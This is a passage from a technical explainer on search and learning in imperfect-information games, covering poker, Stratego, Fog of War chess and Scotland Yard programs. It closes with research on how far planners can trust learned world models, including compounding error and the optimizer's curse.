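Those estimates become possible once the position includes the players' beliefs. The ReBeL paper explains this with a card game in which each player has one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players can't see their own cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and a referee who can see the player's card picks an action using the probabilities for that card.

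Both players hear the announcements and see the referee's choices, so they can work out the same probabilities for every card, and neither has private information. The modified game is strategically identical to the original if the players know each other's strategies. Each position in the modified game is a *public belief state*, which consists of everything both players have seen and the probabilities of each player's possible private hands. Here it contains 104 probabilities, 52 for each player, and an announcement contains 156.

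In the King-or-Jack game, the public belief state starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of the bettor's two possible cards. After a bet, it becomes 0.75 for the King and 0.25 for the Jack if the bettor bluffs with the Jack one time in three. After a check, the bettor certainly has the Jack.

Unlike a single hand, a public belief state has a unique value in a two-player zero-sum game. It is also compact, since a hold'em program needs 1,326 probabilities for each player instead of one for each of the 1.6 million deals. CFR computes regrets hand by hand, so a value network for such a game takes a whole public belief state as input and returns a separate value for every possible hand.

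### Searching again without opening a hole

During a real game, the program doesn't know the opponent's strategy, so it can't be sure its beliefs are correct. In *unsafe search*, the program assumes that the opponent has played an equilibrium strategy so far, calculates its beliefs from that assumption, and then searches. The King-or-Jack game shows why this is dangerous.

Suppose the caller faces a bet and correctly believes that the bettor holds a King with probability 0.75 and a Jack with probability 0.25. Calling loses 2 chips against a King and wins 2 against a Jack, for an average of −1, the same as folding. The search could therefore recommend always folding, but a bettor who knew this would bluff with every Jack.

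*Safe re-solving* prevents this by storing the value of each of the opponent's hands under the previous solution. When the new search begins, the opponent can choose, for each hand, to take that old value or play on. In the example, the old values are 1.67 for a King and −1 for a Jack. If the caller always folded, a Jack would be worth +1, so a bettor with a Jack would gain by playing on. If the caller always called, a King would be worth 2, so a bettor with a King would gain by playing on. Calling two times in three is the only strategy that leaves both hands at their old values, so the search finds the equilibrium again.

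DeepStack, which a team including Schmid built in 2017, repeats this step at every decision. This procedure is called *continual re-solving*. DeepStack was the first program to beat professional players at no-limit hold'em. Its value network learned from randomly generated public belief states, with help from poker knowledge. The ReBeL paper compares this to learning Go from boards with randomly placed stones, because most such situations would never occur in a real game.

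Libratus, which Tuomas Sandholm and Noam Brown built independently, defeated four professionals in January 2017 by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. According to *DeepStack* (2017), Libratus re-solved only near the end of a hand and relied on a simplified version of the game before that.

ReBeL (2020) replaced the random situations with self-play, so its value network learns from belief states that its own searches reach. This mattered in a shortened form of hold'em, where a network trained on random beliefs learned nothing useful. ReBeL also has its own way of searching safely, which is to stop CFR at a random iteration and assume that both players follow that iteration's strategies. The strategies from any single iteration may be far from equilibrium, but their average over the random stopping points is close to it. ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional, by 165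 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69.

### How Student of Games chooses an action

Student of Games combines DeepStack's re-solving with a tree that grows unevenly, like AlphaZero's. Its neural network, the *counterfactual value-and-policy network*, takes a public belief state and returns a value for every possible private hand of both players. It also returns a policy for each hand of the player whose turn it is. In chess and Go, each player has only one possible "hand", so the network's outputs reduce to AlphaZero's.

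The search, called *growing-tree CFR*, starts with the current public state and the states directly after it, then alternates between two phases.

In the *regret update phase*, the program works through the whole tree. It starts at the root with the current beliefs and adjusts them at every action according to how likely a player with each hand is to take it. At the edge of the tree, the network returns values for the resulting beliefs. The program passes these values back towards the root and updates the regrets at every information set. The new regrets change the strategies, which change the beliefs at the edge, so the network must evaluate the edge again in the next update.

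In the *expansion phase*, the program grows the tree by drawing a possible deal from the beliefs at the root and following a path of actions down from it. It chooses these actions using an equal mix of AlphaZero's PUCT formula and the average strategy that CFR has found so far. The PUCT half explores promising actions, and the CFR half directs the search to situations that good players would reach. When the path leaves the tree, the program adds new public states. In chess and Go, it adds only the state that follows the network's highest-ranked move, but in poker and Scotland Yard it adds the states after all the available actions, because an optimal strategy may need to mix several of them.

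The ratio of expansion passes to regret updates varied by game. In poker, the program made only ten expansion passes but ran 100 regret updates for each. In the chess and Go tournaments, it made ten expansion passes for every regret update.

At its next turn, the program re-solves from the new situation. DeepStack could take the opponent's old values directly from its last search, because poker players generally take turns and all bets are public. In Scotland Yard, the last search may not have reached the current public state. Student of Games therefore goes back to the nearest earlier state that the last search covered, places the opponent's extra choice there, and grows the tree only below the current state.

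### Sound self-play

The network learns from games that the program plays against itself. In *sound self-play*, the searches in these games are safe re-solving searches, consistent with the results of earlier searches in the same game. Without that consistency, two searches could compute parts of different equilibria, and the combined strategy might not be an equilibrium.

As in AlphaZero, the strategies found by the search become training targets for the policy. Training the values is harder, because the result of one poker deal doesn't directly show the value of the other hands the players might have held. Each search sends many belief states to the network for evaluation. The program saves some of them and later runs a new search from each one, which produces better values for all the hands. These values become the training targets. The new searches generate further belief states, and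 the program saves a small share of those too, so the network also learns about situations that don't arise in the games. For Go, however, Schmid and colleagues turned this process off and trained the values on final results, as AlphaZero does.

### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 shows that, within a single search, the average strategy from growing-tree CFR approaches an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, down to a limit set by the value network's errors. Growing the tree during the search doesn't slow this convergence, as long as the program never removes states it has added.

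Theorem 2 covers a whole game with repeated re-solving. The exploitability of the resulting strategy is at most

$$(5D + 2)\left(F\epsilon + NU\sqrt{\frac{A}{T}}\right)$$

D is the number of times the program re-solves after the initial search. The bound grows only in proportion to D, so errors don't multiply from one decision to the next. F is the largest number of states at the edge of the tree, and ε is the network's error at each of them. N is the largest number of information sets inside the tree, U is the greatest difference in value that a change of strategy can make, A is the largest number of actions at any information set, and T is the number of iterations in each search. Quadrupling T halves the second term if the tree stays the same size, but doesn't change Fε. Only a better network reduces ε, and a larger tree can increase F.

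The definition of ε had to allow for the correct values to jump when a strategy changes slightly. Schmid and colleagues give an example in which two players each choose heads or tails and the second player wins if the choices differ. If the first player chooses heads 50.1% of the time, the second player's best reply is always tails, so heads is worth −1 to the first player and tails is worth +1. If the first player chooses heads 49.9% of the time, the two values swap. A network that returned 0 for both choices would be far from the exact values in either case, but its values would be correct if the second player chose heads and tails equally often, which is almost optimal. The theorem therefore accepts any values that are correct for some nearly optimal strategy.

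These results show that the method is sound in principle, but they don't show how exploitable the trained program is, because nobody can measure ε in a game as large as hold'em. Schmid and colleagues also show that training would eventually reach the correct values, but only if an exponentially large memory replaced the neural network.

### Results in small games, chess and Go

Exploitability can be calculated exactly in small games, so Schmid and colleagues began with Leduc poker and a Scotland Yard map called "glasses", played with two detectives over five rounds. They took networks from different stages of a single training run and repeated each test with 50 random seeds. In both games, exploitability fell quickly with training, and more search passes lowered it further. This supports the theorems, but the two games have only 1,398 and 11,699 information sets.

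For chess and Go, Schmid and colleagues also retrained AlphaZero, using 3,500 copies playing in parallel, each on its own Google TPUv4 chip. Student of Games used about the same amount of hardware. The table gives Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead means an expected score about ten times the opponent's. The zero point is arbitrary and differs between the two games.

| Chess program | Elo | Go program | Elo |
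|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, 60,000 passes | 592 | AlphaZero, 16,000 passes | 3,139 |
| Stockfish 8, 16 threads, 4 seconds | 530 | AlphaZero, 8,000 passes | 2,875 |
| AlphaZero, 8,000 passes | 455 | AlphaZero, 800 passes | 2,099 |
| Student of Games, 60,000 passes | 420 | Student of Games, 16,000 passes | 1,970 |
| Stockfish 8, 4 threads, 1 second | 382 | Pachi, 100,000 passes | 869 |
| Student of Games, 8,000 passes | 268 | Pachi, 10,000 passes | 231 |
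| Stockfish 8, 1 thread, 0.1 seconds | 0 | GNU Go | 0 |

In chess, Student of Games came fairly close to AlphaZero. Its rating was 172 points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of about 27%. In Go it was far behind. Using 16,000 passes, it won two of 400 games against AlphaZero with 8,000, and even AlphaZero with 800 passes had a higher rating. Schmid and colleagues estimate that it plays Go at the level of a top amateur or possibly a professional. They suspect that MCTS is more efficient than CFR when no information is hidden.

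### Results in poker and Scotland Yard

In no-limit hold'em, Student of Games played 3.1 million matches against Slumbot, the strongest openly available program, and won by 7 ± 3 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Schmid and colleagues call the ±3 a 95% confidence interval in their text and one standard error in their table. Even if it is a standard error, the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 13, so the win is probably real but small. ReBeL had beaten Slumbot by 45 thousandths, and Supremus, an improved version of DeepStack, had beaten it by 176.

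Student of Games also played a *local best-response* player, which uses a poker-specific rule of thumb to search for weaknesses and had found large ones in earlier programs. This player beat an older version of Slumbot by 522 but lost to Student of Games by 434 ± 9. DeepStack had beaten it by a similar margin, 428 ± 87. The result rules out some serious flaws in Student of Games, but the local best-response player could only call or fold, so a stronger opponent might still find a weakness.

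Scotland Yard is a better test of planning ahead. The detectives have 24 rounds to catch Mr. X on a map of London with 199 stations. They see what kind of transport he uses each round but learn his location only in certain rounds. The strongest earlier program, PimBot, used MCTS with determinization and rules written for the game. Student of Games, using 400 passes per decision, won 55% of 2,000 matches against PimBot, which used 10 million. PimBot was no stronger with 10 million passes than with 1 million, so more passes probably wouldn't have let it catch up.

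Student of Games is therefore more general than its predecessors but not stronger in each game. ReBeL's paper tested it only on poker and Liar's Dice, and DeepStack was built for poker. Student of Games also needs less poker knowledge than DeepStack, and it uses one network for all stages of the game. Its advantage over ReBeL is that, like AlphaZero, it can search longer in play than in training. ReBeL's guarantee holds only if it uses the same search algorithm in both.

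### What the method still requires

Student of Games removes AlphaZero's assumption of perfect information, but it builds its search tree with the true rules of the game instead of learning a model as MuZero does.

Player of Games also has to list every private hand or location that is possible in a public state, which is at most 1,326 hands per player in hold'em and 199 locations in Scotland Yard. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) calculate that the corresponding set can reach 10^18 positions in a form of chess with hidden pieces, far too many to list.

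The number of possible bets is also a problem. A player in no-limit hold'em can have up to 20,000 actions. Schmid and colleagues report in their main text that they cut these to four or five for training, but their supplement lists only three: fold, check or call, and bet one amount. The program draws that amount at random for each hand, between half the pot and the whole pot.

The search also takes a lot of computation. The beliefs change with every regret update, so the number of network evaluations grows with the square of the number of iterations. In chess and Go it grows only linearly, because the program can evaluate each position once and store the result.

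Finally, the guarantees apply only to two-player zero-sum games. Schmid illustrates the problem with other games using two drivers who meet at a crossroads. In one equilibrium the first driver goes and the second stops, and in another they do the reverse. If each driver plays their strategy from the equilibrium in which they go, they crash.

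## What if the hidden possibilities are too many to list or the rules are unknown?

Student of Games has to list every hand a player might hold, which is possible in Texas hold'em because there are only 1,326. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces could move to, so a million positions often fit what a player has seen, and sometimes a billion do. As in poker, a sound search must also include what each player might think the other considers possible. Zhang and Sandholm give an example of two positions that look unrelated but are linked by nine steps of such reasoning. Going through a full set of 10^18 positions would take about 32 years at a billion positions a second. In Stratego, a board wargame with concealed pieces, each player can arrange the pieces in more than 10^33 ways.

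A program for games this large has to work without a full list of the hidden possibilities. Obscuro discards positions that are unlikely to matter, Ataraxos samples them from a trained network, and LAMIR sorts them into a few groups. All three give up some of the guarantees that Student of Games has. Other programs have reached top-level play without searching, so it isn't obvious how much search helps in these games.

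### Obscuro: leaving out remote possibilities

Zhang and Sandholm's Fog of War chess program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position that fits its observations, usually a million or fewer. Before each move, it draws at most a few hundred of these at random and adds them to the tree left over from its last search. It then trims the tree using *knowledge-limited unfrozen subgame solving* (KLUSS).

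Suppose White knows that the real position is A, but Black can't tell A from B. If B were real, White couldn't tell it from C, and if C were real, Black couldn't tell it from D. A sound search includes all four positions, because White's best move in A depends on what Black does when unsure between A and B, which depends on what White would do when unsure between B and C, and so on. KLUSS drops D because White knows that Black knows that White has ruled it out.

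D could still affect the best move in A through B and C, so KLUSS isn't always sound. Zhang and Sandholm argue that such remote possibilities rarely matter in practice. An earlier version of the method also kept White's strategy from the last search fixed in situations White isn't really in, such as B. KLUSS recalculates that strategy along with everything else. Obscuro scored 58.0% over 1,000 games against a copy of itself without this change.

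The rest of Obscuro's search resembles growing-tree CFR, the method in Student of Games, but uses a faster form of CFR. When it adds positions to the tree, only one player explores unusual moves while the other follows the current strategy, so the search avoids lines that neither player would choose.

Obscuro uses Stockfish 14 to evaluate new positions. Stockfish's score assumes that both players can see the whole board, so beyond the edge of the search tree, Obscuro gives no value to a piece being hidden. Inside the tree, CFR accounts for hidden information, and Obscuro can bluff. Using Stockfish works because Fog of War chess is so close to normal chess. Stratego has no comparable engine.

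To see how much Stockfish contributed, Zhang and Sandholm replaced it with a simple formula that counts material and visible squares. The full program scored 81.9% against this weakened version. The weakened version still scored 55.0% against the previous best Fog of War program, which Zhang and Sandholm had built in 2021, so the new search was an improvement even without Stockfish.

Limiting randomness was one of the most useful changes. Obscuro chooses among at most three moves, and it randomizes only when its calculated strategy looks safe. It scored 70.2% against a version without these limits. Equilibrium play in this game requires some randomness, but a strategy calculated in a few seconds probably gives some probability to bad moves.

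Obscuro scored 85.1% over 1,000 games against the 2021 program. It then won 97 of 100 games against people of varying strength and beat the top-ranked player on chess.com by 16 games to four. That player had a night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten. Each side had three minutes plus two seconds a move, which probably helped the program, though people rarely play this game more slowly. Obscuro ran on consumer hardware.

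### DeepNash: Stratego without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board. A piece's rank stays hidden from the opponent until it fights another piece, and a player wins by capturing the enemy flag. Obscuro can store every chess position that fits its observations, but Stratego has too many possible arrangements for any program to do the same. Google DeepMind (2022) concluded that tree search would not scale to Stratego. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced the company's program DeepNash, which takes each move directly from a policy network.

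Training such a network by self-play is difficult because the players' strategies can cycle. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and the first wins if the coins match. If the first player shows heads more often, the second learns to show tails. The first then switches to tails, the second to heads, and neither settles on the equilibrium of half heads and half tails.

*Regularized Nash Dynamics* (R-NaD), DeepNash's training method, stops the circling by changing the rewards. A player with strategy π who takes action a receives

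$$r'(a) = r(a) - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference strategy and η sets the strength of the pull towards it. The opponent's adjustment also enters the player's reward with the opposite sign, which keeps the game zero-sum. If the reference strategy shows heads half the time and the player now shows it 90% of the time, each heads lowers the player's reward by 0.59η and each tails raises it by 1.61η.

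With this pull, learning settles on one pair of strategies, which is an equilibrium of the altered game, not the original one. R-NaD therefore makes that pair the new reference and starts again. Over many rounds, the reference moves towards an equilibrium of the original game.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon in 2022, which put it among the top three players in the site's history. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this overstated its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 Stratego World Championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including losses to most of its highest-ranked opponents. Sokota and colleagues built a rival program, so they aren't neutral, but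 the championship record suggests that DeepNash was below the best humans.

### Ataraxos: sampling the hidden pieces

The program Ataraxos also starts with a network trained by self-play. As in DeepNash, training pulls the policy towards a reference strategy, which here moves at random. The pull and the size of each training step start large and shrink together.

Ataraxos adds a *belief network*, which predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. The network trains on recorded self-play games, where the true pieces serve as the correct answers. It predicts one piece at a time, using its earlier guesses, so it can produce a complete, plausible arrangement without listing all the possible ones.

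Before each move, Ataraxos draws a set of arrangements from the belief network. It tries its candidate moves on them and lets the policy network play both sides for up to 40 single moves. It then averages the predicted results for each candidate. A thousand of these playouts take about 1.3 seconds on one H100, a high-end graphics card. Finally, it makes one more training-style update, which applies only to the current decision:

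$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\sum_a \pi(a)\hat{Q}(a) - 0.02\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{net}}) - 0.002\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

$\hat{Q}(a)$ is the average result of the playouts for move a. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the update favours good moves but penalises departures from the network's policy and, more weakly, from the random reference. Suppose two moves start with equal probability under both policies. If one move's average result is 0.02 higher, the update raises its probability to about 71%. A lead of 0.1 raises it to 99%.

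This search avoids the mistake in the example of the two Kings, where the opponent in the search adapted to cards that a real opponent couldn't see. In Ataraxos's playouts, the opponent's moves come from a fixed network that receives only the opponent's own information. But this simulated opponent also can't adapt when Ataraxos changes its strategy, as a real one can, so the update must stay small. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty for departing from the network's policy, Ataraxos's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 that the network scored without search. They explain that the search had learned to exploit quirks of its own network that other opponents don't share.

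The method has no guarantee like the one in Student of Games' second theorem, and it can't keep improving indefinitely with more time, because it imitates a single training step. But it doesn't need a list of possible hands. In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026), senior author Gabriele Farina says that real tasks often have too many possibilities to enumerate.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. It won 15, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the program's strategy was fixed, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2025 World Championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

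Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, though this relies partly on a DeepNash researcher's memory of how long training took. Ataraxos also learned from far fewer games, about 160 million compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion.

The same approach worked in three other games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side, versions of Ataraxos won all four of their 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own, the approach set new records with two to five players, averaging 24.86 points out of 25 with three. It also beat the best earlier programs at *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Theorems about two-player zero-sum games don't cover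 Hanabi or *dou dizhu*, so those results show that the method can work well in games where equilibrium play isn't known to be safe.

### LAMIR: learning the model as well

Obscuro and Ataraxos both search with the exact rules of the game. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) introduces LAMIR (Learned Abstract Model for Imperfect-information Reasoning), an algorithm that searches with a learned model instead.

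MuZero has one hidden state for the whole situation. LAMIR needs one for each player, because the players know different things. Its dynamics function takes both states and both players' actions:

$$\bar{s}_1', \bar{s}_2', r, e = g(\bar{s}_1, \bar{s}_2, a_1, a_2)$$

It returns the two next states, the reward r and a prediction e of whether the game has ended. Another function predicts each player's legal actions. Training compares every predicted state with the one computed from what the player actually saw next, much as EfficientZero's consistency loss does.

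A model like this could still produce far too many information sets to search. LAMIR therefore sorts each player's information sets into at most L groups in any public situation. With L = 10, for instance, ten groups would represent the 1,326 hands in hold'em. One network produces the groups, and another assigns each real information set to the group it most resembles. Kubíček and Lisý tried several definitions of resemblance. The simplest compares only the legal actions, another adds the moves that a policy trained with R-NaD would make, and the most detailed adds the player's past actions.

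During play, LAMIR builds a shallow tree from these groups, finds a strategy with CFR+, and re-solves at every turn as DeepStack does. At the edge of the tree, each player chooses among several variants of the R-NaD policy for the rest of the game, and a value network estimates the result of every pairing. The opponent in the search can therefore respond to a weak strategy by choosing a variant that does well against it. This method also avoids having to train a value network on public belief states.

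Kubíček and Lisý first tested LAMIR on games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. In Goofspiel, both players hold the same numbered cards and use one each round to bid for a prize, with bids kept hidden in the version they used. With five cards, a public situation contains at most 30 information sets. In Oshi-Zumo, another bidding game, a public situation can contain 625. They did ten training runs for each setting. When L was large enough, LAMIR was less exploitable than R-NaD with the same amount of training, whichever definition of resemblance LAMIR used.

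With L = 30 and the most detailed definition, every information set in five-card Goofspiel had its own group. The strategy was still slightly exploitable, mainly because the dynamics function predicted some rewards wrongly.

In larger versions of Goofspiel, some decisions involve more than 10^18 possible states. Kubíček and Lisý trained LAMIR three times and R-NaD six times on each version, with 3 million games per run, and then played the trained agents against each other. LAMIR won the following shares of the games.

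| How LAMIR groups information sets | 10 cards | 13 cards | 15 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| By legal actions | 54% | 61% | 80% |
| By the R-NaD policy's moves | 62% | 58% | 62% |

LAMIR won more than half of its games in every case, but the grouping made a large and unpredictable difference. The reported margins of error, about a third of a percentage point, are roughly what chance would produce over 100,000 matches, so they probably don't reflect variation between training runs. A high win rate against R-NaD also doesn't show that LAMIR is hard to exploit in games of this size.

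LAMIR avoids needing the rules, but its approach has significant drawbacks. Its model has no chance nodes, so Kubíček and Lisý don't intend it for games with dice or shuffled cards, including poker. Grouping information sets can also make a player in the model forget something the real player knows. CFR's guarantee still holds in Goofspiel when this happens, but it may not hold in Stratego or Fog of War chess. The tree pairs each group of one player's information sets with each group of the other's, so doubling L can quadruple its size. LAMIR also still learns from complete games played in a simulator, with both players' information visible, though it doesn't use the simulator when it plays.

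*NashDreamer* (2026) applies a learned model to hidden-information games with chance, including Leduc poker and a 13-card Goofspiel with random events. Its model represents possible outcomes with discrete codes, as Stochastic MuZero's does. Like Dreamer, it trains a policy on imagined experience from the model. The policy starts learning from this experience only after the model has trained for 1,000 to 2,000 steps, because earlier predictions would be highly inaccurate.

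### How much does search add?

The best evidence comes from Sokota and colleagues, who tested Ataraxos with its search switched on and off.

| Test | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Stratego, Elo rating | 2,095 | 2,218 |
| Barrage Stratego, score in 50 games against Niemeijer | 55% | 67% |
| *Dou dizhu*, average score against PerfectDou | 0.152 | 0.199 |

PerfectDou was the strongest earlier *dou dizhu* program, and a positive score means that Ataraxos beat it. Search helped in all three games. The Barrage result is the weakest evidence, because chance could easily produce a difference of 12 percentage points between two 50-game series. But Niemeijer played the version with search second, after he had already seen much of the program's style, which should have made that series harder for the program.

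In Stratego, search raised the rating by 123 points and used about 300 times as much computation per move. Part of the gain came from good guesses about the hidden pieces. When the researchers replaced the belief network with beliefs that assumed the opponent moved at random, the rating fell to 2,148, which removed more than half of the gain from search.

The network was very strong in all three games even without search. It beat Niemeijer and two other leading players at Barrage, and it beat PerfectDou. This fits a wider change in how researchers train programs for hidden-information games. According to MIT News, researchers had long assumed that methods based on game theory would clearly beat general-purpose ones. Max Rudolph and colleagues tested this on standard benchmarks and found that a well-tuned general-purpose method with a simple regularizer did as well or better.

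Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, went further and left out search altogether, although Lisý had worked on LAMIR and Schmid on Student of Games. In Generals.io, an online strategy game, two armies spread across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Players see only their own territory, the squares next to it, and running totals of each side's land and troops.

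The agent learned only from wins and losses against itself, over seven days on four graphics cards. It then played on the public ladder for two months and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Some of its advantage may come from speed, since turns last half a second. Still, the margins are large enough to show that a program can reach the top of a complex hidden-information game without looking ahead.

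A policy network may also keep track of hidden information without a separate belief network. Straka and colleagues found that one component of their agent's network tends to focus on the likely location of the enemy base. In turns after the armies had met but before the base was visible, it focused on the correct 3×3 block of squares 32% of the time, and on that block or a neighbouring one 79% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 12% for random guesses. They haven't shown that the agent uses this information to choose its moves, and they didn't test whether search would make it stronger.

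Obscuro, the main example on the other side, was not trained for Fog of War chess. Its strength comes from search combined with an evaluation borrowed from ordinary chess. More thinking time helps it, but with diminishing returns. With an eighth of a second to think, it scored 56.4% against a version given a sixteenth of a second, while with 16 seconds it scored 52.3% against a version given 8. The eight doublings from a sixteenth of a second to 16 seconds add up to about 240 Elo points for 256 times as much thinking time.

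Search is therefore most valuable when a good evaluation already exists or when training has left mistakes that a program can correct during play. In most of these games, self-play training now contributes more to a program's strength than search does, and it takes little compute because the games are easy to simulate. Ataraxos's simulator runs millions of board updates a second, and the one for Generals.io runs more than 40 million turns a second on a single graphics card. Few tasks outside games can be simulated this fast.

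## How far can a planner trust a model it has learned?

Without a fast simulator, a planner must rely on a model learned from experience. MuZero's model can support excellent play and still be wrong about much of the environment, because it is trained only to predict rewards, values and policies.

### Right about value, wrong about the rest

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the theory of such models. They start from the *Bellman operator*, the step by which a planner computes the value of a state from the states that may follow it:

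$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\big]$$

The policy π picks the action A, which brings a reward r and leads to a next state S′. The function v gives the value of that state, and γ discounts it. A model's version of the operator, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$, uses predicted rewards and next states. The model is *value equivalent* to the environment for a set of policies and value functions if the two operators give the same result for every policy and function in the set.

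Suppose the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the garden, but a robot's model has them swapped. If both rooms are worth 0.7 for the robot's task, the mistake changes no value, and the model is value equivalent. But if the task changes and the robot needs a spade from the garden, planning with the same model will take it to the kitchen.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or value functions to the set that defines value equivalence can only rule models out. If the set includes every possible policy and function, only a perfect model remains, provided the network can represent one. With a smaller set, the model can leave out details that don't matter for the task. This is useful because a network too small to represent the whole environment may still be able to represent a value-equivalent model.

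MuZero learns from its own games, so its model should be most reliable for the policies that played them. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), Lunar Lander and *Breakout*, with 20 or 30 trained agents for each. The researchers fed sequences of actions to each agent's model and compared the total reward it predicted with the true total.

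Even for MuZero's own policy, the predictions were accurate only over a few steps, and the error grew steadily with the length of the sequence. When He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games, the model's error was larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to play. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later. These errors limit planning, because a planner improves by finding better actions than the ones it already takes.

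### Errors that grow with depth

*Compounding error* explains part of the growth. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets five steps in a row right with probability 0.95^5, or about 77%, and 20 steps with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. At 99% accuracy per step, the probability of getting 20 steps right is about 82%.

In practice, a model's errors aren't independent. One wrong prediction can put the model in a state unlike any in its training data, where its next predictions are worse. Other errors are harmless, such as misplacing a ghost on the far side of the maze in a game like Pac-Man.

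Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, made the errors visible by training MuZero with a decoder that turns hidden states into pictures. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku (five in a row), the predicted boards were clear for the first few steps and blurry after 20. In three Atari games, the pictures went wrong sooner, especially for small moving objects. Prediction didn't cause all of the blur, since the decoder couldn't show the ball in *Breakout* even from the current screen. The predicted states also drifted from the real ones beyond five steps, which is as far ahead as MuZero is trained to predict.

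Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole Gomoku search tree. In one branch, a player put a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. A classical chess engine can't make such mistakes. Its evaluation of a position may be wrong, but every position in its tree is legal, and any checkmate it finds is real. Searching one move deeper therefore gives the engine new facts about the game, whereas it gives MuZero another prediction that depends on all the earlier ones.

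The impossible positions did little harm in Gomoku because the predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps after the game had ended. Averaging in MCTS also helped in Go, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled, but it made no difference in *Pong*, where the errors tended to be in the same direction.

More search passes kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, scores fell once the search reached thousands of passes. The Atari agents had trained with only 18 passes per move, so these search trees were far larger than the ones built in training.

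### Why search finds the errors

Averaging can cancel random errors, but a planner also picks the action with the highest estimate, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. Suppose a planner has an accurate estimate of 0.6 for one action, based on long experience. It also considers some unfamiliar actions, each with a true value of 0.5, and its estimates of these have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

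| Unfamiliar actions considered | Average of the highest estimate | Chance that at least one looks better than 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 40% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.75 | almost 100% |

The model is no worse in the last row than in the first. The planner chooses badly more often because it has more errors to choose from. This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, give an approximate size for it. If N candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the one that looks best is overrated by about

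$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

The overestimate grows slowly with N but in direct proportion to σ. A search can therefore do more damage by moving into regions where the model has little data than by trying more candidates. Choosing a plan because the model wrongly predicts that it will go well is called *model exploitation*. Random error is enough to cause it, whereas the confounded gamble that misled MuZero required a hidden cause in the data.

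In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned model of a scene from the shooting game *Doom*, where it had to dodge fireballs for up to 2,100 time steps. In early experiments, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it formed, neither of which works in the real game.

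Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust the randomness of their learned copy of the game. At the lowest setting, the agent survived 2,086 steps in the copy but only 193 in the real game, where random play lasted 210. The monsters in this version of the copy never fired, whatever the agent did, so the agent could score high without finding a way to exploit the model. With more randomness, the agent survived 918 steps in the copy and 1,092 in the real game. Too much randomness made the copy so hard that the agent learned less.

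That agent trained a policy inside the model and didn't search when it acted. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed exploitation during a single search. Their main planner, the cross-entropy method, refined sampled action sequences much as TD-MPC2 does, but normally for 30 rounds. After every round, they ran the current plan in the real simulator.

On a task called Wall, in which the agent has to go through a door to another room, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the outcomes the model predicted kept improving. The predicted outcomes looked about as good for plans that failed as for plans that worked, so they didn't help identify the failures. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern with a different planner, whose over-optimism nearly doubled as it optimised its plans for longer.

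Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the recorded positions, the agent moved half as far as it did in the images. The model learned both versions, and its error on the usual validation test was normal. Retraining it on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Exploitation of the model's errors is therefore common but not universal, and replanning can hide it. Stopping each search after ten rounds and allowing a second plan gave 88% success on the Wall task without any repair to the model.

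### How much search adds despite the errors

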